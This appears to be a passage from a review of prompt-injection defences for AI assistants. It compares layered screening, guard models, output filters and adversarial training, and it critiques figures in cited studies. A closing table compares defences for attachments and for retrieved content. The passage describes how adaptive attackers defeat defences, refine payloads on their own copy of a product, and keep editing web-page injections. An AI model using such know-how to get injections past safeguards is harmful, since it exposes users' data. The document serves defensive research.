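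The error rates for harmless queries are also doubtful. Ahmed and colleagues report that the full system wrongly blocked or altered 4.8% of harmless queries, compared with 5.1% for input screening alone. Adding layers can't unblock a query that the first layer has blocked, so the rate should not fall. They explain that the second layer leaves fewer injections for the third to examine, but this doesn't account for the drop because harmless queries contain no injections. The three sources of attacks they describe also add up to 2,240 examples, not the 2,840 they report.

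The attacks in that test were fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the payload until it works. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies of such attackers. Zhan and colleagues defeated all eight indirect-injection defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. Nasr and colleagues reported rates above 90% against 12 published defences, including some against jailbreaks. According to the paper, the attackers in these studies had information about the model or the defence's decision boundary that an outsider may not have.

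Attackers can also make progress without inside access. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated campaigns of 500 rounds of direct attacks, in which the attacker played the user and tried to extract protected information. The strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. A filter on the output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is easiest to build when the developer knows in advance which information to protect, and it would be harder to write one for every sensitive sentence in a user's mailbox.

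Developers of layered defences reply that an attacker has to get the same payload past every layer. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that this is harder when the layers detect different things, and that the most durable defences use properties an attacker can't easily change, such as the source of a text. Ahmed and colleagues accept that an attacker who knows their phrase list and thresholds could evade detection. They propose monthly retraining to shorten how long a new attack works.

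It is reasonable to reply that this lowers risk, but that doesn't justify multiplying success rates as in the calculation above. An adaptive attacker looks for payloads that pass every layer, so the layers' failures aren't independent. A classifier and a strict rule about recipients are less likely to fail together than two classifiers trained on similar attacks, which may miss the same payload.

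Training the model against a wide range of attacks may also help. He et al. found that a training method can discover many successful attacks that all rely on the same trick, so the model learns to resist little else. In their Qwen3-4B experiment, the attack generator with the higher success rate produced the less robust model after training. They therefore rewarded their generator for finding new strategies. On AgentDojo, adaptive attacks against the resulting models succeeded 0% to 10% of the time, and the models remained almost as useful as before. This result, which other groups have yet to confirm, is a counterexample to the idea that adaptive attackers always win easily. It may not carry over to a PDF pasted into the user's message, because He et al. assumed that the attacker could not change that message.

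Attackers using either channel can test an injection on their own copy of a product before targeting anyone. If the injection then fails against the victim, an attacker who sent a file usually has to persuade the victim to upload another one, while an attacker who owns a web page can keep editing the payload.

| Defence | Effect on attachments | Effect on retrieved content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
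| Scanning for hidden text | One scan of the original file can be enough | Needs repeating when the source changes | *CrackedPDFs* tested PDFs, but not adaptive attackers |
| Limiting who can write to a source | None | Useful for internal documents, impractical for most mailboxes | No measured effect |
| Spotlighting | Could separate the file from the typed request, but untested on real uploads | Small or inconsistent benefit in recent tests | Hines and colleagues; *AgentShield*; *Beyond Instruction Override* |
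| Guard models | Must scan user messages, and long files may cause more false alarms | Can work well if trained on tool results | Sehwag and colleagues tested typed text; Dingeto and Leeney tested tool results |
| Removing unneeded tools | Cheap if the task only needs the file | Less useful if the task needs the tool the attacker wants | Sehwag and colleagues; *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* |
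| Checking destinations | Addresses in a file are ordinary text, so more requests need a judgement | Can use fields such as an email's sender | *SPILLWAY* describes the method for tool-using agents |
| User confirmation | An unrelated action may stand out | An extra action may look routine | Product demonstrations and approval rates, with no comparison of channels |
| Filtering output | Same filter on both channels | Same filter on both channels | *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested direct attacks only |
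| Three combined layers | Depends on whether input screening covers files | Fewer successful attacks overall, with no separate rate for retrieved content | Ahmed and colleagues used fixed attacks and older models |
| Deleting the payload | Usually one file and one conversation, plus any saved memory | May involve many copies, index entries and saved memories | Follows from how products store content, with no measured effect |
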